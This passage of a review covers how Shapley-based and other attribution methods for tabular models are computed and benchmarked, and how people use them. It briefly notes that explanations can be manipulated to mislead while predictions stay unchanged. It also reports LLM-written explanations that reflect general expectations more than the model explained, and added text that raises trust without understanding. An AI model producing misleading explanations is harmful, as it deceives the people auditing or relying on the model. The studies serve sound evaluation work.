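Exact Shapley values are practical only when the value function allows a shortcut like TreeSHAP's. Nadel and Wettenstein list three such value functions for the raw score of boosted trees: interventional, path-dependent, and one that fills in unknown features from a single reference row. All three have polynomial-time algorithms, whose running time grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. For neural networks, the same computation is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula.

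The choice of scale also affects how hard Shapley values are to compute, because a probability, unlike the raw score, is not a sum over trees. Guy Van den Broeck and colleagues proved in 2021 that computing exact Shapley values for the probability predicted by a logistic regression can be intractable, even when the features are independent.

The conditional value function is harder still to compute. Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that finding exact conditional values is intractable even for trivial models when the features are correlated through a single hidden cause. The problem is also #P-hard when the distribution consists of the rows of a data table. With a realistic number of features, software therefore has to approximate conditional values or assume a distribution that makes them tractable.

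The repair based on sufficiency is also hard to compute. Létoffé and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard for a class of logic circuits on which ordinary Shapley values take polynomial time, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Even checking whether a set of features guarantees the output, which is quick for a single tree, is hard for a sum of trees. The value functions that are quick to compute for boosted trees are thus the ones Huang and Marques-Silva's objection applies to.

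### Attribution and causes in the world

A feature can be important to a model and have no connection with the outcome. Suppose a credit bureau's score equals the applicant's true risk plus an error that depends on which branch filed the record, and another column holds that error. The best model subtracts the error from the score. For an applicant with a true risk of 0.4 and a branch error of 0.5, the bureau's score is 0.9. If the average risk is 0.2 and the average error is 0, SHAP gives +0.7 to the bureau's score and −0.5 to the branch error. The branch has nothing to do with default, but a reader might take the −0.5 to mean that its customers are safer borrowers.

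Statisticians call such a column a suppressor variable. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, SHAP, LIME, permutation importance, partial dependence and counterfactuals all give importance to suppressors. These results are correct as descriptions of the model, which does use the column, and mislead only readers who take them as findings about borrowers.

An attribution also cannot show what would happen if someone changed a feature in the real world. Suppose low income and default go together in a lender's records. Low income might cause default, or illness might cause both, with income having no effect of its own. If the records don't include illness, both cases can produce the same table, and therefore the same model and attributions. Raising borrowers' incomes would prevent defaults only in the first case. To tell the two apart, the lender needs information outside the table,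 such as a trial that gives extra income to randomly chosen borrowers and counts the defaults.

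## Tests of faithfulness on benchmarks

Experiments can measure how often an explanation method goes wrong on ordinary tables, which proofs cannot do. Nobody knows the right explanation of a real model's prediction, so every experiment needs a substitute for it. Researchers have used three: data generated by a known rule, the change in the model's prediction when they alter the row, and the accuracy a model loses when retrained without the top-ranked features. The results depend heavily on which substitute they choose.

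### Synthetic data with known answers

In a synthetic benchmark, the researcher writes the rule that produces the outcomes and so knows which features matter for each row. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) uses three kinds of synthetic dataset, each with 5,000 rows, 20 features and three classes. In the linear task, five features determine the class through weighted sums. In the sparse task, five features act through curves and products, such as sin(*x*₀) + *x*₁². In the interaction task, six features act mostly through products such as *x*₀*x*₁. The remaining columns are noise. Katakam trained a neural network on each dataset and compared several attribution methods with the known answer. The table gives each method's rank correlation with the true ranking, where 1 is a perfect match, and the share of credit it gave to noise columns.

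| Method | Linear: correlation | Linear: noise share | Sparse: correlation | Sparse: noise share | Interaction: correlation | Interaction: noise share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 7% | 0.52 | 24% | 0.53 | 40% |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 16% | 0.51 | 41% | 0.47 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 25% | 0.40 | 45% | 0.43 | 53% |
| LIME | 0.70 | 17% | 0.36 | 62% | 0.23 | 63% |

Katakam's own method, AGOP-IxG, filters the model's gradient to keep the directions that matter across the training data. LIME nearly matches it on the linear task, as expected of a method that fits a linear model, but comes last on the other two tasks. On the interaction task, LIME gives 63 percent of the credit to noise features, compared with 70 percent if credit were spread evenly over all 20 features.

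These rankings don't carry over directly to boosted trees. The SHAP version was an approximation designed for neural networks, and AGOP-IxG needs gradients, which are zero almost everywhere in a tree model.

The known answer also depends on how the benchmark defines a contribution. On the sparse and interaction tasks, Katakam defines a feature's true contribution as its value times the slope of the true score, so the benchmark can mark exact Shapley values as wrong. Suppose the score is *x*₀*x*₁ + *x*₂, each feature averages zero, and a row has the values 1, 1 and 0.8. The slopes give contributions of 1, 1 and 0.8, so *x*₂ comes last. The exact Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, so *x*₂ comes first.

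Moreover, the known answer describes the rule behind the data, while an attribution describes the trained network. On the two harder tasks the networks reached 100 percent accuracy on noisy training labels, so they had probably memorised some of the noise. If so, a faithful explanation would give the noise columns some credit. Katakam scores only the rows that the network classified correctly, which reduces this mismatch but doesn't remove it.

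Piaggesi and colleagues avoid the mismatch by using the known rule itself as the model. They compared LIME and SHAP with their own method, ILLUME, which trains one neural network to give every row its own linear transformation, then fits a single readable model to the transformed rows. They scored each attribution list by its similarity to the true one, with 1 meaning that the two are proportional. With four features that all mattered, LIME scored 0.42, SHAP 0.30 and ILLUME 0.59. With 64 features, of which 16 mattered, LIME scored 0.05, SHAP 0.03 and ILLUME 0.08. They used KernelSHAP, which relies on sampling, so some of SHAP's drop is probably sampling error that TreeSHAP would not have.

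### Changing the row and rerunning the model

Perturbation tests do not require a known rule. A deletion curve starts from the full row, resets the features to neutral values one at a time in ranked order, and records the prediction after each step. If the ranking is good, the prediction falls early, so a lower average over the curve is better. An insertion curve starts from the neutral row and restores the features in the same order, so a higher average is better.

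Suppose the neutral row for the refused applicant is an applicant with a high income and no missed payments. If income is ranked first, the deletion curve is 1.2, −0.2, −0.2, with an average of 0.27. If missed payments is ranked first, the curve is 1.2, 0.2, −0.2, with an average of 0.40. The insertion average is 0.40 with income first and 0.27 with missed payments first, so both tests favour ranking income first.

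The two tests can also contradict each other. One example is a model that adds 1.0 if at least one of two credit bureaus reports missed payments and 0.1 if the applicant rents, applied to an applicant who rents and has missed payments reported by both bureaus.

| Ranking | Deletion curve | Average (lower is better) | Insertion curve | Average (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau 1, bureau 2, renting | 1.1, 1.1, 0.1, 0 | 0.575 | 0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.775 |
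| Bureau 1, renting, bureau 2 | 1.1, 1.1, 1.0, 0 | 0.80 | 0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 | 0.80 |
| Renting, bureau 1, bureau 2 | 1.1, 1.0, 1.0, 0 | 0.775 | 0, 0.1, 1.1, 1.1 | 0.575 |

The middle ranking does best of the three on insertion and worst on deletion. Once one bureau's record has been inserted, the second adds nothing, so rankings that put the second record last do better on insertion. The model's score falls only after both records have been deleted, so rankings that put them together at the top do better on deletion. This example has no sampling error, so more computation would not resolve the disagreement between the two tests.

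Faithfulness correlation uses the size of the attributions as well as their order. The analyst picks several sets of features, resets each set to neutral values, and correlates the drop in the prediction with the sum of that set's attributions. For the refused applicant, resetting missed payments lowers the score by 1.0, resetting income lowers it by 1.4, and resetting both also lowers it by 1.4. The Shapley values for these sets sum to 0.45, 0.55 and 1.0, so the correlation is 0.64. Attributing everything to income and nothing to missed payments would give a perfect correlation of 1, although clearing the missed payments alone would reverse the refusal. The prediction gap, which the greedy ranking is designed to maximise, is a similar measure that uses random replacement values instead of neutral ones.

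Stability tests, also called sensitivity or robustness tests, measure how much an explanation changes when the input row changes slightly. Some report the average change and others the largest. Instability is a defect when it comes from random sampling, as it does in LIME. But stability does not show that an explanation is faithful, because a method that returned the same explanation for every row would be perfectly stable. An accurate explanation of a tree model should also change abruptly where the prediction does.

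Piaggesi and colleagues tested explanations for both stability and faithfulness, using XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost models trained on 18 real datasets. The methods ranked in nearly opposite order on the two tests. For stability, they compared each row's explanation with those of its nearest neighbours in the same predicted class. LIME scored 0.98, ILLUME 0.96 and TreeSHAP 0.37, where 1 is best. For faithfulness, they checked whether rows with similar predictions had similar explanations. TreeSHAP scored highest, though ILLUME's 0.66 was statistically level with it, and LIME scored 0.23.

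That faithfulness measure has its own bias. In the loan model, all applicants with a high income get the same score, but their Shapley values differ depending on whether they have missed payments. The measure penalizes SHAP for this difference, although the Shapley values are correct.

### Removing features and training again

Resetting features can make the model score rows that could not occur. Remove-and-retrain tests, such as the one by Gajewski and colleagues, avoid this by training a new model without the top-ranked features. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better ranking.

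Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, ran this test on LightGBM with three datasets: the strength of concrete-like mixtures (15 features), adult incomes (11) and crime rates in US communities (121). They removed features one at a time and added up the losses, multiplying each loss by 0.8 once for every feature already removed so that the top-ranked features count most. They measured losses in R², the share of variance explained, for strength and crime, and in accuracy for income.

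| Method | Strength | Income | Crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | 0.436 | 0.056 | 0.136 |
| Each feature alone | 0.352 | 0.061 | 0.171 |
| ShapG | 0.502 | 0.057 | 0.203 |
| Sampling Owen | 0.532 | 0.073 | 0.201 |
| Exact Shapley values of retrained performance | 0.532 | 0.070 | too slow |

Liu and colleagues propose Sampling Owen. The same group's earlier method, ShapG, limits the Shapley calculation to groups of related features. Both methods estimate how much each feature adds to the performance of a retrained model. The method in the last row does too, calculating Shapley values by training a new LightGBM model for every subset of features. This took nearly 12 minutes on the strength data, compared with 0.11 seconds for TreeSHAP.

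TreeSHAP's low scores are unsurprising, because it explains the output of the model in use, which is a different task from the one tested here. The ranking in the second row orders features by how well a model performs when trained on each one alone, without using the model being explained. It still beat TreeSHAP on two of the three datasets, so the test measures which columns carry information about the outcome at least as much as it measures how the model uses them.

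The same weakness can hide a feature the model relies on heavily, if another column carries the same information. Katakam saw something similar when retraining neural networks on an adult-income table. Removing the top 5 to 10 percent of features raised accuracy from 81.5 to about 82 percent for four of the five methods. Over the whole test, the best and worst methods differed by less than 2 percent on that table and by about 2.4 percent on credit-card defaults, although they had differed widely on the synthetic data.

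*Local MDI+* (Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer tree method that did well in retraining tests. It uses the fact that a tree makes the same predictions as a linear regression with one column for each split. The column has one value for rows that go left, another for rows that go right, and 0 for rows that never reach the split. In the plain version, called LMDI, a feature's contribution is the sum of the terms for its splits, which equals its path contribution. Local MDI+ adds the feature's raw values as another column, uses rows left out of the tree's training, and fits the regression with a penalty that shrinks unreliable terms.

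On 12 datasets, Liang and colleagues kept only the top-ranked features of each row, set the others to their averages, and retrained a random forest. The table gives the average rank of each of the four methods, where 1 is best.

| Method | Top 10% kept | Top 20% kept | Top 40% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local MDI+ | 1.33 | 1.17 | 1.08 |
| LIME | 2.33 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| LMDI | 3.25 | 2.92 | 2.92 |
| TreeSHAP | 3.08 | 3.42 | 3.50 |

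Local MDI+ gave the most consistent feature lists across five forests trained with different random seeds. In a simulation with groups of correlated features, it was the only method tested that still ranked the true features first when the correlation reached 0.99.

These results have two limits. Local MDI+ fits its regression to the actual outcomes, which helps it in tests of how well the chosen features predict outcomes but makes its explanations reflect the forest less and the data more. The experiments also used only random forests, so there is no evidence yet for boosted models. Liang and colleagues expect the method to work for XGBoost but leave that to future work.

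### OpenXAI and its successors

For some years, researchers each tested their methods differently, which made results hard to compare. OpenXAI, which Chirag Agarwal and colleagues released in 2022, combined tests, datasets, trained models and public leaderboards in one package. It measured faithfulness, stability and fairness, judging fairness by comparing explanation quality between groups of people. For logistic regression models, the coefficients served as the known correct explanation. The other models in the package were neural networks, so the leaderboards were little help to people who use boosted trees.

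Quantus, another open-source toolkit, now has a wider range of metrics. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) count 27, including nine for faithfulness and four for robustness. They count one of each in the widely used library Captum. Quantus works with any method that returns a number for each feature. However, many of its metrics were written for images. To run its version of the deletion test, Pereira and colleagues had to reshape each table row so that the software would treat the features as pixels.

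There is still no common standard. Katakam, Liu and colleagues, and Piaggesi and colleagues each designed their own tests, so nobody can rank their methods on a single leaderboard.

### The disagreement problem

Two explanation methods often give different lists of top features for the same prediction. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in 2022. They measured how many top features two lists share and whether those features have the same ranks and signs. Sarpong and Commey report that the study covered six methods and four benchmarks, and that the median rank correlation was below 0.5 even between methods that people treat as interchangeable. Signs can also differ, as they did for the second-class ticket of the boy on the *Titanic*.

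Krishna and colleagues also asked data scientists what they do when explanation methods disagree. Many had no principled way to choose and used rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method.

Sarpong and Commey propose a more orderly procedure. The analyst first checks that both methods explain the same output, since one may use the raw score and the other the probability, and that they treat the features in the same way. The analyst then compares their value functions and baselines, and finally measures each method's sampling error against a longer run. The methods disagree in substance only if the two lists still differ after these checks. For boosted trees, the second step probably explains most differences, because TreeSHAP has no sampling error and its variants differ mainly in the value function.

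*GRANITE* (2026) also attributes disagreement to how a method fills in missing features and how it handles interactions. It therefore looks for regions of the data where the methods agree. In the loan model, for example, the 50 applicants with a low income have an average score of 0.6. Within this group, the refused applicant's missed payments account for the remaining 0.6 in any order of the features, because income no longer varies. However, the explanation now leaves out income and uses a different baseline from the one for everybody else.

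Disagreement can also come from the models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares the SHAP values of different models that make the same prediction for the same row, across 20 datasets and 93,510 comparisons. In 76.8 percent of the pairs with matching predictions, the top three features differed in at least one place, though this is a strict measure because a swap between third and fourth place is enough to count. In 8.0 percent, the top three had no feature in common. When one model was tree-based and the other linear, 87.6 percent of the pairs differed. The explanations can still be correct, since two models can reach the same prediction by using different features. But the choice of model can affect an audit. If sex is among the top three features of a logistic regression but not of an XGBoost model, an audit of the first will raise a concern that an audit of the second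 will miss, even for people who get the same prediction from both.

It is also possible to make explanations misleading on purpose while leaving the model's predictions unchanged, as Kim and colleagues note in *φ-Table*.

### Explanations written by language models

Many systems now use a language model to turn the output of explanation tools into prose. The prose may be fluent but describe how a model of that kind usually behaves, instead of how the model being explained behaves. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, using gradient-boosted classifiers for three well-known datasets on diabetes, reoffending and credit. From each dataset they removed the most important feature, which was also the one anyone would expect to matter: glucose for diabetes, number of prior crimes for reoffending, and loan amount for credit. They then retrained the classifier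 and asked for explanations again.

The researchers scored each explanation by having a second language model derive five predictions from it, each about how a particular edit to the row would change the classifier's probability. They then ran the classifier on the edited rows to check each prediction. A random explanation would score about 0.5.

| Explanation written by | Original classifier | Expected feature removed |
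|---|---|---|
| Language model with no access to the classifier | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| TalkToModel, an earlier question-answering system | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Language model using tools freely | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Language model using tools in fixed steps | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| The same, with its claims checked | 0.70 | 0.71 |

On the original classifiers, a language model that was not given their output scored highest. General knowledge about diabetes or reoffending was enough to predict which way the probability would move. A high score on a familiar dataset is therefore weak evidence that an explanation describes the particular classifier.

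After the expected feature was removed, the same language model scored lower, while most of those that could query the classifier declined less. The size of the drop is uncertain because the paper's table gives 0.60 and its text gives 0.68. Most of the drop came from the reoffending data, and on the diabetes data the score rose from 0.71 to 0.79 after glucose was removed. The test had only 12 questions per dataset, and every explanation came from one small model, Qwen3-8B. Kim and colleagues also did not count how often the explanations still named the missing feature, which would have been the most direct test of whether the language model was relying on expectation.

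The last row of the table shows the method Kim and colleagues propose. The language model splits its draft into separate claims, edits the data row to test the doubtful ones on the classifier, and removes those that fail. The checks made little difference on these tabular datasets. In a video game, where general knowledge helps less, they raised the score from 0.17 to 0.46. Asking the language model to reconsider its draft raised it only to 0.18.

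### Whether the metrics agree

Pereira and colleagues tested the metrics themselves. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and an XGBoost model on each of 32 datasets and explained a few rows per class with LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation, which resets one feature at a time and records the change in the prediction. The table shows average results for their largest group, models with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 70 to 75 percent, on rows that all three models classified correctly.

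| Metric | LIME | KernelSHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate (higher is better) | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Selectivity, a deletion test (lower is better) | 0.495 | 0.500 | 0.488 |
| Average sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.17 | 1.11 | 0.13 |
| Maximum sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.38 | 1.77 | 0.84 |

The first two rows are both meant to measure faithfulness, but one separates the methods by a wide margin and the other hardly separates them. Feature ablation scores best on the first almost by construction, as Pereira and colleagues point out, because that metric correlates the attributions with the effect of resetting features, which is what feature ablation measures. The best method also differs between the two sensitivity measures.

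Some of KernelSHAP's instability probably comes from using only 200 samples per explanation on datasets that average 93 features. TreeSHAP would have given exact values for the tree models. LIME ran with a very narrow kernel, which may explain its low faithfulness. The figures are therefore a poor guide to which method is best, but good evidence that the choice of metric can determine which method comes out ahead.

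In tests on tree models, too, the ranking of explanation methods depends on the metric. TreeSHAP ranked first on faithfulness in Piaggesi and colleagues' comparison but last in most of Liang and colleagues' retraining tests, where LIME beat it. The best method also changed when Gajewski and colleagues switched to retraining on housing data. The metrics measure different things, rather than one quality with different amounts of error, and averaging them into one score would hide that.

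A lender therefore has to choose the test that matches its question. Retraining suits decisions about which data to buy. To test an explanation of a refusal, the lender should edit the application and rerun the model in use, because that model made the decision. Neither test shows whether the explanation helps its reader, which only experiments with people can measure.

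## Controlled experiments with lay users and data scientists

In a controlled experiment on explanations, researchers show an explanation to some people and not to others, then compare how well the two groups do on the same task. Most participants are students or paid online workers, though a few studies recruit data scientists.

### Four measures that can disagree

A simulation test checks whether people can predict the model's output. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two versions. In forward simulation, a person sees a row and its explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output, then predicts what it would be for an altered row. Other experiments measure whether people make better decisions with an explanation, whether they follow the model more often when it is right than when it is wrong, or how they rate their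 own satisfaction and understanding.

The refused loan applicant shows how someone can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Someone who sees a baseline of 0.2 and Shapley values of 0.45 and 0.55 can add them up, get 1.2, and correctly predict a refusal without knowing how the model works. Asked about the same applicant without the missed payments, this person would probably subtract 0.45 and wrongly predict another refusal. They would pass the forward test but fail the counterfactual one, and might still be satisfied with the explanation. The values also don't show whether the refusal was a good decision, because they add up to the model's output even when the model is wrong.

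### Early experiments

Lundberg and colleagues tested whether people divide credit as Shapley values do. They showed the fever-and-cough tree to 34 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, told them that having both symptoms raised a patient's risk from 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the symptoms. The most common answer was 30 each, which matches the Shapley values. Fewer people gave more to fever, the first split in the tree, and fewer still gave more to cough, as path contributions do. This is mild support for SHAP, because the two symptoms play the same role in this tree and people might halve the points without any theory. The study also didn't ask the workers to use an explanation for a task.

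In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran simulation tests of five explanation methods on text and tabular data. Only two methods gave clear improvements. LIME did so on tabular data, and the researchers' own method, which uses typical examples, did so in counterfactual tests. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them.

Readable models can be hard to use too. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out the outputs of models usually considered readable, and to say how a small change to the input would affect those outputs. Participants were less accurate when the models required more arithmetic operations.

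*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) reports a series of experiments in which about 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two or eight features, and participants either saw its coefficients or did not. People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model could predict its outputs better, but they did not follow its advice more closely. Seeing the coefficients also made people worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

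Training in machine learning does not prevent people from misreading explanations. In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using SHAP plots and plots of InterpretML's additive models, and surveyed 197 data scientists. Participants trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed.

### How people reason from attributions

In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied why people succeed or fail with attribution charts. They first asked 20 undergraduates to think aloud while predicting a model's output, then tested 335 participants online. Each online participant saw one dataset, reduced to five features, and predicted which of two labels the model had chosen. One group saw no explanation. A second saw importance bars, which show how strongly each feature affects the prediction but not which label it favours. A third saw signed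 bars, which show both. Each of two sessions had ten practice rounds with feedback, followed by 18 test cases with the explanation and 18 without. The table gives the share of correct predictions, where guessing would score about 50 percent.

| Explanation in practice | Visible in the test | Adult income (XGBoost, LIME) | Forest cover (XGBoost, SHAP) | Wine quality (neural network, LIME) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
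| None | – | 68% | 58% | 61% |
| Importance bars | yes | 80% | 62% | 65% |
| Importance bars | no | 74% | 59% | 69% |
| Signed bars | yes | 86% | 95% | 84% |
| Signed bars | no | 80% | 57% | 67% |

Signed bars helped most while people could see them. All the undergraduates used them the same way, comparing the total length of the bars on each side and choosing the longer side. This works because attributions add up, at least roughly, to the model's score, but it amounts to reading the answer off the chart. On the forest data, people who had practised with signed bars scored 95 percent with the bars in view. Without them they scored 57 percent, about the same as people who had never seen an explanation.

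Bin Rawshan and colleagues report that people who practiced with explanations had a significant advantage even after the explanations were removed. Their detailed tests support this in only one of six comparisons, the one for importance bars on the wine data.

The importance bars didn't show which way each feature pushed the prediction, so people who saw them had to work that out themselves. Some remembered the directions from earlier predictions and added up the bars accordingly. Others looked for earlier cases with similar values on the features with the longest bars. A few treated the bars as if they were the data, reasoning that if one feature's bar was longer than another's, the wine must be of a certain type. The researchers estimated that 22 to 35 percent of sessions fitted a strategy that ignored the bars. Readers of a LightGBM importance chart, which also shows no directions, may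 face the same problem.

The results describe people who could already read the charts, because the researchers excluded another 165 who failed a short comprehension test.

### Whether explanations change minds

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) tested decisions instead of simulation. Participants predicted whether each of 15 university students in Portugal would graduate or drop out, saw an AI system's suggestion, and then chose again. The 283 participants saw either no explanation or one of three that showed how much each feature mattered: highlighting in the data table, a bar chart, or a text.

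Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5 percent on their first choice to 72.3 percent on their second. But the AI system was right in 11 of the 15 cases, or 73 percent, so they would have done as well by copying it every time. When its answer differed from theirs, they switched 48 percent of the time when it was right and 34 percent of the time when it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but not reliably.

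Many participants did not read the explanations closely. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation that asked readers to choose the wrong answer, and 87 percent of the people shown that explanation missed it. The instruction came with the easiest case, where the AI system agreed with everyone's first choice, so participants had little reason to read on. In general, people took about half as long to make their second choice when the system agreed with them.

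Text and bar charts seemed the most persuasive. Compared with no explanation, text multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5 and bar charts by 4.9. The paper describes these figures as "times as likely", which overstates the effect. If the chance of switching is 36 percent, multiplying the odds by 6.5 raises it to 79 percent, about double. Among participants without experience of AI, text led 77 percent to switch when the system was right and almost as many, 73 percent, when it was wrong.

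The comparison between formats is weaker than it looks because the researchers tested text and bar charts in a later round with a different system. This change may account for some of the difference between formats. In the first round, they fixed the suggestions in advance and then constructed explanations to fit them. In the second, they used a simple trained model and SHAP values.

### When an explanation can help at all

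Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use decision theory to work out how much an explanation could improve decisions. They start with an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each combination of facts goes with each outcome and always takes the best action. Suppose this person already has the loan application and the model's score. The explanation is computed from those two things, so each pair of application and score comes with exactly one explanation, and seeing it rules nothing out. With *R* for the ideal decision-maker's expected payoff, *X* for the features, *Ŷ* for the prediction and *Z* for the explanation:

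*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*)

If the person can see everything the model sees, the prediction adds nothing either, for the same reason.

An explanation can therefore help only someone who falls short of this ideal, who may not have seen some of the features or may not know what they imply. A loan officer who knows that applicants with missed payments and a low income nearly always default learns nothing useful from attributions of 0.45 to missed payments and 0.55 to income, but a new officer might. An explanation can also help people use facts that the model lacks. If the applicant started a better-paid job last week, the officer can see from the 0.55 attributed to income that the refusal rests largely on an outdated figure.

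Guo and colleagues turn this into quantities that researchers can estimate before testing an explanation on people. If the 20 loan applicants with both problems default and the other 80 repay, someone who knows only these totals would predict repayment for everyone and be right 80 percent of the time. An ideal decision-maker who saw the applications would always be right, so an explanation could add at most 20 percentage points. If loan officers are already right 95 percent of the time without an explanation, it could add at most 5.

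They applied the method to two earlier experiments with text. In one, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. They did this poorly on their own, and explanations raised their accuracy by 8 to 10 points. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. People's own judgments in that task already contained nearly all the information the explanations could provide.

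In the hotel experiment, highlighting words at random still raised accuracy by 7 points, and the confidence intervals for random and real highlighting overlapped. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from something other than the content of the explanation.

The argument assumes that the ideal decision-maker knows the true frequencies. After a recession or a change in fraud tactics, nobody knows them, and an explanation might reveal that a model depends on a pattern that no longer holds. Guo and colleagues' estimates come from labelled past cases, so they would miss this benefit.

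### Pooled results

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a meta-analysis in which AI agents found and coded 420 papers on people working with generative AI, yielding 1,955 effect sizes. People with AI help outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI system alone, people with AI help did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Spillner and colleagues' participants also improved on their own first choices without beating the AI system.

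The same researchers' 2024 meta-analysis, which covered 370 effect sizes and mostly conventional AI, found a similar pattern (0.64 and −0.23). According to Guo and colleagues, about half of its experiments included explanations, which did not significantly improve decisions. In the 2026 analysis, by contrast, people gained more from AI help in experiments where the system gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

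The newer result has little bearing on boosted trees, because Vaccaro and colleagues excluded experiments that used simple predictive models. It also compares different experiments, and those with explanations may have differed in other ways. The researchers tested many characteristics of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and call the results exploratory. The 2024 result is the better guide for a SHAP chart shown beside a credit score.

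### Understandable features and added text

An attribution is of little use to someone who doesn't know what the feature means. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, tried to fix this before training. Online participants rated how well they understood each feature in two datasets, one on telecoms customers and one of medical measurements for predicting who smokes. For each dataset, the researchers trained one random forest on the five most informative features and another on the five that people understood best among the eight or nine most informative. In the medical data, selecting for understanding replaced two laboratory measurements, GTP and serum creatinine, with age and weight.

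Choosing understandable features changed balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, by less than 0.2 percentage points. Limiting the model to five features may have lowered it much more. Forests trained on all 24 medical features averaged 83.1 percent, compared with about 75.5 percent for either five-feature version.

One study turned TreeSHAP values into sentences and tested two versions, one with understandable features and one without, on two groups. When 60 people saw both versions side by side, the estimated chance that they would choose the one with understandable features was 64.5 percent for the telecoms data and 71.5 percent for the medical data. Another 59 people rated each explanation on a scale from 10 to 50, and their ratings of the two versions differed by only 1.03 and 0.08 points, neither statistically significant. Side-by-side choices may detect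 smaller differences than ratings do, but people may also simply prefer familiar words. The study did not test whether either group understood the explanations.

Adding text to charts also improves ratings of understanding and trust. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 online participants seven charts, five of them about tabular data, both alone and with text written by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model. On a five-point scale, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Participants with the least experience of explanation tools gained most. The SHAP summary plot had the lowest average rating for understanding, 3.32 across both conditions.

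Truss and colleagues did not test participants' understanding. They also prompted the language model to mention any accuracy improvements reported in the source studies. One text, about inspecting circuit boards, included the claim that such charts had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 percent. Claims like this could raise a reader's trust without improving their understanding.

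*ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) added text to SHAP charts for an XGBoost model that predicts liver disease. On average, five lay readers rated the charts' understandability at 1.55 out of 5 without text, 2.64 with generic text, and 3.28 with text based on a description of the features and the model's purpose. Early versions of the text sometimes confused the model's average prediction with the patient's own, so the researchers added definitions to the prompt. One of the improved texts still linked a patient's enzyme level to possible alcohol use, which is not in the data.

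Higher trust isn't always a good result. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested six kinds of explanation chart on biased models. People understood LIME charts best, with an average score of 41.2, followed by two kinds of SHAP chart at 39.7 and 38.7, while anchors scored 23.0. The better people understood a chart, the less they trusted the model, largely because they were more likely to notice the bias. This finding is correlational, but it shows why a rise in trust is hard to interpret unless the experiment also records whether the trust was warranted.

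### What these experiments leave open about expert work

Bin Rawshan and colleagues chose topics that participants would know little about, and replaced labels such as "low-quality wine" with neutral ones. This makes it easier to isolate the effect of an explanation, but it removes what an expert would bring to the task. A doctor or fraud analyst knows things that are not in the table, works with far more than five features, can learn over months where a model tends to fail, and has to answer for mistakes. In the student drop-out experiment, half of the final choices took less than six seconds.

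Spillner and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues on whether easier tests can stand in for real decisions. Results on substitute tasks, such as predicting an AI system's output, did not predict results on actual decisions, and neither did people's ratings.

Experts may also want different things from an explanation than lay users do. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026), ten novices and ten machine-learning experts used partial dependence, permutation importance and KernelSHAP. The experts were more critical of missing detail, though the difference in overall ratings was not statistically significant (p = 0.082). Dwiyanti and colleagues also tested their charts on two doctors, who rated the SHAP charts without text at 3.25, about twice the lay users' score. The doctors saw little difference between the generic and tailored text and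 wanted short explanations.

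## Experiments with fraud analysts and clinicians

A few researchers have tested explanations on professionals, using real cases from their work. Such experiments are rare because experts are few and their time is expensive. The longest series comes from Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software. Its researchers, some working with universities, published three studies between 2021 and 2026.

### Data, then a score, then a reason

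Online retailers let a model approve or decline most card payments and send the uncertain ones to human analysts. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations at this step. Three professional analysts judged 1,300 past payments to one retailer, all from the range of scores where its model, a variant of a random forest, was unsure. They reviewed 200 payments with only the transaction data, then 200 with the model's score added, then 900 with an explanation as well. LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter, which computes path contributions, each produced a third of the explanations. Every explanation listed the six largest contributions in the same format, with features that raised suspicion in red and those that lowered it in green.

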